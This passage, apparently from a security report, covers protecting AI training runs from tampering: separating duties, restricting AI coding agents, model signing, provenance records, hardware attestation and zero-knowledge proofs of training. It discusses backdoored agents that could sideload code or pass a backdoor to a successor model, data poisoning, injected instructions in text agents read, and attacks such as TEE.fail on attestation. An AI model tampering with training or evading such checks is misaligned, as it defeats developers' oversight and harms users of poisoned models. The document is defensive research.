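This division is hard to enforce if one program does both jobs. Researchers often need to change the training loop, which may also write the log or compute the hashes. A mistake or malicious change could then alter both the run and its record. The checking program should run on separate machines, under accounts that researchers cannot use, and read the checkpoints and batches directly.

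Credentials can also undermine the division. In one of IBM's scenarios, Hawkins found the password for a client's model-tracking server in plain text in a researcher's notebook, so anyone who took over the notebook could log in to the server. An account that could submit new results but not replace an existing model would have limited the damage.

Requiring two approvals helps only if an attacker cannot easily obtain both. Google introduced its rules partly because an outsider might take over one employee's computer and use that person's access, and a second approver helps in that case. A second approver did not help LiteLLM in October, if Arghire's early report is right, because the attackers held more than one person's token. A company could require approvers to confirm each change with a physical security key, which an attacker cannot copy from a log or a repository.

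AI agents that write training code need the same restrictions as researchers, and probably stricter ones. An agent reads large amounts of text from outside the company, any of which could contain an attacker's instructions. It may also have a backdoor, like the agents in the *Kerkoporta* experiments. If an agent could sideload code into a training job, it could tamper with the run without submitting anything for review.

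An agent should therefore have its own account, with permission to propose code and run small experiments but not to approve changes, edit a manifest or log in to machines during a large run. A second agent is a weaker reviewer if it runs on the same model, because the same misleading text could fool both agents and any backdoor would be present in both. This risk is greatest when a company uses its current model to help train the next one, because a backdoored agent could pass the backdoor on. At least one approval should come from a person, and changes to the validation system should not depend on the agent's model.

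## Signatures, provenance records, hardware attestation and proofs of training

Isolation and fixed inputs protect a training run only if the company applies them, and a customer or regulator usually cannot watch. Even within the company, the team that releases a model may not be the team that trained it. All of these people need evidence they can check after the run. They could replay the run, but that requires the code, the data and a lot of computing time. Signatures, provenance records, hardware attestation and mathematical proofs require less access, but each still requires the verifier (the person or program that checks the evidence) to take something on trust.

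### Signing the finished model

To sign a model with Sigstore, a developer hashes the model's files and writes a short statement listing each file with its hash. The software signs this statement and attaches the certificate or public key needed to verify it. The package is tiny because it contains hashes of the weights rather than the weights themselves. In *Sentry*, it was 558 bytes for a model with a single hash.

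Sigstore also frees developers from having to look after long-term signing keys. Hugging Face had let developers sign models with GPG, an older system, but few did, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suspect that managing the keys was too much work. With Sigstore, a developer can log in through an existing account and sign with a key that expires soon afterward, so someone who stole the key a month later could not sign anything with it. Someone who stole the account could still sign as the developer, although a public log of signatures gives the developer a chance to notice.

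Hashing large files takes most of the time. A processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, compared with 34 seconds to save it. A 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). This delay is minor before a release, but it is a nuisance for a company that wants to check a model every time it loads one.

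The usual way of hashing a file is slow because each block's hash depends on the result for the previous block, so the blocks must be processed in order. Hashing the blocks separately and combining the results in a tree lets a GPU work on thousands at once. The fastest version of this in *Sentry* ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the usual method on a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function.

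Hashing on the GPU also improves security. If a processor checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an intruder can change them in between, a gap like the one SUNSPOT used. *Sentry* hashes the copy already in the GPU's memory. It can also hash each layer separately, so if a developer fine-tunes only some layers, a verifier can detect tampering in the others by checking that they still match the original.

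A signature still cannot show that the weights were correct when the developer hashed them. *Sentry* assumes that whoever signs the model is secure. If an intruder has altered the run, the developer will unknowingly hash and sign the altered weights, and the signature will be valid, as it was on the compromised Orion updates.

Signing a model earlier leaves an intruder less time to replace it before it is signed. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the trainer of a model, whose training job produces the weights, from the publisher, who uploads them. If only the publisher signs, an intruder can replace the file in storage beforehand, and the replacement will get a valid signature. Google therefore planned to build signing into training frameworks, so that a job could sign its checkpoint as soon as it produced one. It also planned to let model hubs sign at upload, because some frameworks would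 not support signing and a late signature was better than none.

### Recording how the model was made

A provenance record covers the process as well as the file. The manifest for the fine-tuning run on 64 GPUs listed what the run was allowed to use, and a provenance record would list what it did use. A record in the style of SLSA would contain roughly the following:

- the hash of the finished checkpoint
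- the platform that ran the job and signed the record
- the training program, its version and the settings
- a hash of every input, including the dataset and the starting checkpoint
- the times at which the job started and finished

Google has long experience with such records for ordinary software. SLSA, which it released in 2021, began as a public version of its Binary Authorization for Borg system. In April 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Google was adopting SLSA's format for its models. Each signed record would tie a model to the service account that trained it, an account belonging to a program rather than a person. Google could then check every model against the key it expected and would notice if an insider had overwritten the weights. It planned to add information about the training data later.

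Collecting that information is difficult, and the white paper compares several ways of doing it. The libraries that load data and save checkpoints could log what they handle, but a job can read files without them. Google's storage systems already log every file access, but it is often hard to tell which model an access was for. The paper's ideal is to run each job in a sandbox, which would give the most complete record.

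The record also has to come from a system that the job's owner does not control, or the owner could invent it. An ordinary build service meets this condition because developers only submit source code and the service runs the build. Researchers control much more of a training job, and the job needs GPUs, which build services don't usually offer. Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that high SLSA levels would require purpose-built training services. They doubted that sandboxing a whole run just to protect its record was practical, and were considering whether storage logs could make up for the lack of a sandbox.

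### Whether a record only moves the trust

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, a related format for signed records, move the problem of verifying a training run without solving it. A verifier who cannot check the checkpoint has to trust whoever issued the record. An attacker who takes over the issuer, or the training environment the issuer vouches for, can obtain valid provenance for a poisoned model.

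In the Orion attack, an accurate record of the source code that the build server fetched would not have shown the file swap. A similar record for a training run would not show examples that an intruder added to the batches in memory.

Still, records take away some of the intruder's options. Suppose a company trains a model in four stages, and the record for each stage includes the hashes of the checkpoint it started from and the one it produced. Each stage's output hash must match the next stage's input hash. Swapping a checkpoint in storage between two stages will break that match, so an intruder has to get inside a running stage or take over the system that signs the records.

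Logs from a separate system also make tampering within a stage harder. If an intruder makes the data loader read an extra file from shared storage, the storage log will show the access even if the job's own record leaves it out. Someone has to compare the two records for this to work, and the comparison would not catch poisoned text that a program writes directly into memory. Such a program could easily hold 250 documents, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

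Records are most clearly useful after an attack. If Google discovered that someone had broken into a training platform, it could look up which models the platform had produced and decide which to examine or retrain. It could do the same if a training framework turned out to have a faulty mathematical operation. Google would not need to trust every entry, because a record that places a model on the compromised platform during the break-in is reason enough to examine that model.

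LAION-5B shows what happens without provenance records. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in this dataset of about five billion captioned images. It recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could produce a full list of those models, because no software linked the dataset to them.

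They also doubt that today's formats can represent how models descend from one another. A merged checkpoint has several parents, and a distilled one inherits from both its teacher and its training data. The record should also include the test scores and thresholds that decided which candidate the company released, because changing a threshold can change which model it releases even if the training inputs stay the same. Commercial secrecy may be a harder obstacle. Developers often want to keep their data and methods private, so a record passed between companies may leave out the entries an investigator most needs.

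### How hardware attests to a run

A trusted execution environment reduces the number of people who could falsify a record. The processor blocks the rest of the computer from accessing the memory of a protected program or virtual machine. An administrator who controls the host can switch off the protected program or machine but should not be able to read or change what it is computing.

The processor also hashes the software that it loads, which engineers call measuring it. In a typical scheme, it starts from a fixed value m₀ and folds in one component at a time:

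m₁ = H(m₀, firmware)

m₂ = H(m₁, operating system)

m₃ = H(m₂, training program)

The last value, m₃, depends on every component and their order, so a change to the firmware changes m₃ even if the training program is the approved one.

Remote attestation lets a verifier elsewhere check the result. The verifier sends a random number, and the processor returns a report containing this number and the measurement, signed with a key that only the processor should hold. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the report is new. The verifier then compares the measurement with the value that the approved software should give.

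*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built at Intel that applies this to machine learning. The system assumes that a developer rents computing from an outside provider and downloads models and datasets from public hubs, and that any of these parties may be dishonest or compromised. It trusts those who check the evidence, use the model or keep the log.

Atlas works in these steps:

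1. A program beside the training job hashes each dataset, model and settings file that the job takes in.
2. It compares those hashes with known good values in a log that allows additions but no deletions.
3. The job runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX technology, while the program tracks changes to the weights and settings.
4. When the job ends, the program hashes the outputs and signs a record of the whole run with a key created inside the protected environment.
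5. The record includes hashes of the records for the job's inputs, which links it to the earlier stages.

A verifier can follow the links in provenance records back from a deployed model to its original data. If someone replaced the training program before the job began, the hardware attestation's measurement of the program would differ from the approved one.

In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8 percent. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on fine-tuning a BERT language model and a system that ranks search results, with base models of up to about 2 billion weights. They argue from its design that Atlas resists attacks, but do not report trying to break it.

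The prototype also does not support training across several machines, which the paper leaves to future work. This is a serious gap for a large model. One compromised machine can push the averaged gradient in any direction, so every machine would have to attest itself, and the machines would have to protect the gradients they exchange.

### The GPU, and attacks with physical access

Most training computation runs on GPUs, so protecting only the CPU leaves much of the run exposed. Nvidia has offered a confidential mode for its data-center GPUs since the H100. Intel's approach depends on TDX Connect, which extends the protected area from the CPU to an attached GPU. In October 2025, Spoczynski and Melara still listed hardware attestation as a future feature of their GPU framework because it needed TDX Connect. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that hardware attestation was promising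 but did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

The protection also assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. Atlas explicitly excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. In October 2025, academic researchers published a physical attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its motherboard, watched the encrypted traffic and recovered the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for software that never ran in a protected environment. The researchers also used the attack to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

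A dishonest cloud provider could attach the device, but an intruder working from another country, as those at SolarWinds apparently did, could not. The attack is also a problem for a verifier who accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip, because a key taken from one server can sign reports about a run somewhere else. A company that trains on its own machines can protect itself against keys stolen elsewhere by accepting only the keys of those machines.

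Attestation has a more basic limit that better hardware will not remove. The processor measures the software it loads but does not check whether that software is malicious. If an intruder adds a second loss term to the training code before the company approves it, the approved measurement will include that term, and the hardware will protect the poisoned run from interference. The same holds for poisoned data that the company has hashed and approved.

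Hardware that protects a virtual machine from outside access also does little against a program already running inside it. SUNSPOT ran on the same Windows system as the compiler, so if that whole system had been one protected virtual machine, the hardware would not have separated the two. Measuring the full disk at startup could have exposed SUNSPOT, but only if SUNSPOT was already on the disk and somebody knew the clean value. A training company would do better to put a small, fixed program in the protected environment and allow nothing else to run there.

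### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the machine. The prover gives the verifier a short file showing that a stated computation gave a stated result, without revealing the private inputs. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines what a proof of training should guarantee, using a method that trains decision trees. An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces one must know a dataset from which the declared procedure yields the model. The proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

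The trainer first publishes a commitment to the weights and the data. Like a hash, the commitment is short and fixes the contents, but it also lets the trainer later prove facts about the contents without disclosing them. The proof system then converts the training step into equations in whole numbers. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums that many systems check with a method called sumcheck.

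For example, let f(x, y) = 3x + 2y + xy, and suppose the prover claims that the values of f at the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The prover adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, g(x) = 7x + 2.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11, then picks a random x, say 5. The claim is now that the remaining sum is g(5) = 37.
3. The prover sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 7y + 15.
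4. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 15 + 22 = 37, picks a random y, say 4, and computes h(4) = 43.
5. The verifier checks f itself at that one point: f(5, 4) = 15 + 8 + 20 = 43.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false claim goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick that point. Real systems choose from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers. A sum of a million terms needs only about 20 rounds, so checking is quick even when the computation is large.

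Functions such as softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, do not reduce to simple sums. For these, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why producing the proof is slow. GPUs are fast at arithmetic with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, including gradients. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system processed one layer at a time.

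### How far proofs of training have come

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with defining zero-knowledge proofs of training. Their 2023 system handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about 1,000 weights. In 2024, the Kaizen system proved full training steps for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took 882 seconds per step.

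The next advance came from proving less of the training. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, fine-tuned language models with a LoRA adapter, so the original weights stayed fixed. Their proof covers the forward pass, the gradient calculation and the update. They tested six models with between 3 and 13 billion weights on one A100 GPU:

| Model | Proving one step | Making the commitments | Checking the proof |
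|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, the fastest | 122 seconds | 156 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| OPT 13B, the slowest | 249 seconds | 554 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

Each step used a single training example. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the step itself.

That might be tolerable for a small job. Proving one pass through 100,000 examples at the slower rate would take one A100 about 290 days. 290 A100s could do it in about a day, since the steps should be provable in parallel once training is over. Making new commitments at every step could roughly triple the work. For a pretraining run that took 90 days on 100,000 GPUs, if the proof took a thousand times as much computation as the training, the same cluster would need almost 250 years. The true factor could well be higher, because pretraining changes every weight.

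Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report faster proofs, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and combine the steps into one certificate that takes less than a fifth of a second to check. Xia and colleagues note that the paper does not give the size of the model, so the speed is hard to compare with that of zkLoRA. The more useful part for detecting tampering is a proof that each batch came from the committed dataset by the declared sampling rule, which would rule out both the data-ordering attacks and documents that a compromised loader adds in memory. The method replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent.

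In October 2026, Liang and colleagues took a different approach, proving a finished checkpoint's loss on a text rather than anything about the training run. The developer commits to the checkpoint, an auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves the checkpoint's loss on it. The order matters because a developer who knew the text in advance could train the model to do well on it. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the researchers estimated that proving the main operations would take 131 seconds. They added up timings for separate operations, some of them estimated, and did not run one complete proof.

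Such a test would miss most backdoors, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary text and its loss would look normal unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. The method could still be valuable after an attack. If investigators had published the trigger, a customer without access to the weights could ask for a proof of how the committed checkpoint responds to it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

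A proof of every training step would stop an attack like SUNSPOT more reliably than any other method here. Even an intruder who controlled the whole cluster, including the machine that makes the proof, could not prove that an altered step followed the declared recipe. This guarantee depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. A large quantum computer could solve the problems zkLoRA relies on, but Xia and colleagues describe other proof systems, based on hashes, that would probably remain secure.

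A proof can be valid even if the declared recipe is bad. If the committed dataset contains poisoned documents, the proof will still be valid and the model will have the backdoor. zkLoRA also takes the adapter's random starting values as given, so a verifier would need separate evidence that nobody had chosen them deliberately. The verifier also has to check what the proof covers, because a proof that covers only the adapter does not show whether the original model was clean.

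Akgül and colleagues suggest combining protected hardware to control access to the data with proofs to verify the arithmetic. In practice, a large developer today can sign every checkpoint and link the records of every stage with little overhead, and add attestation where its hardware supports it. Proofs are realistic only for small fine-tuning jobs. Replaying such a job on a second cluster would take far less compute, so proofs are useful mainly when the verifier must not see the weights or the data.

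| Method | What it proves | What the verifier must still trust | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signing | The file has not changed since a known party signed it | The signer and everything that happened before signing | The files of Llama 3.1 405B, signed by Meiklejohn and colleagues |
| Provenance record | A named platform reported these inputs and this process | The platform and whoever signs its records | Google was adopting it for its own models in 2024 |
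| Trusted execution environment, as in Atlas | Measured software ran on genuine hardware | The chip's maker, the physical security of the machine and the approved software | Fine-tuning on one machine, with base models of about 2 billion weights |
| Proof of a training step, as in zkLoRA | The step followed the declared recipe on the committed data | The cryptography, the recipe, the data and the starting values | Adapter training for models of 13 billion weights, one example per step |
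| Proof of a test result, as in zkLLMPoT | A committed checkpoint has a stated loss on chosen text | The cryptography and the choice of text | 13 billion weights and 512 tokens, from timings of separate operations |
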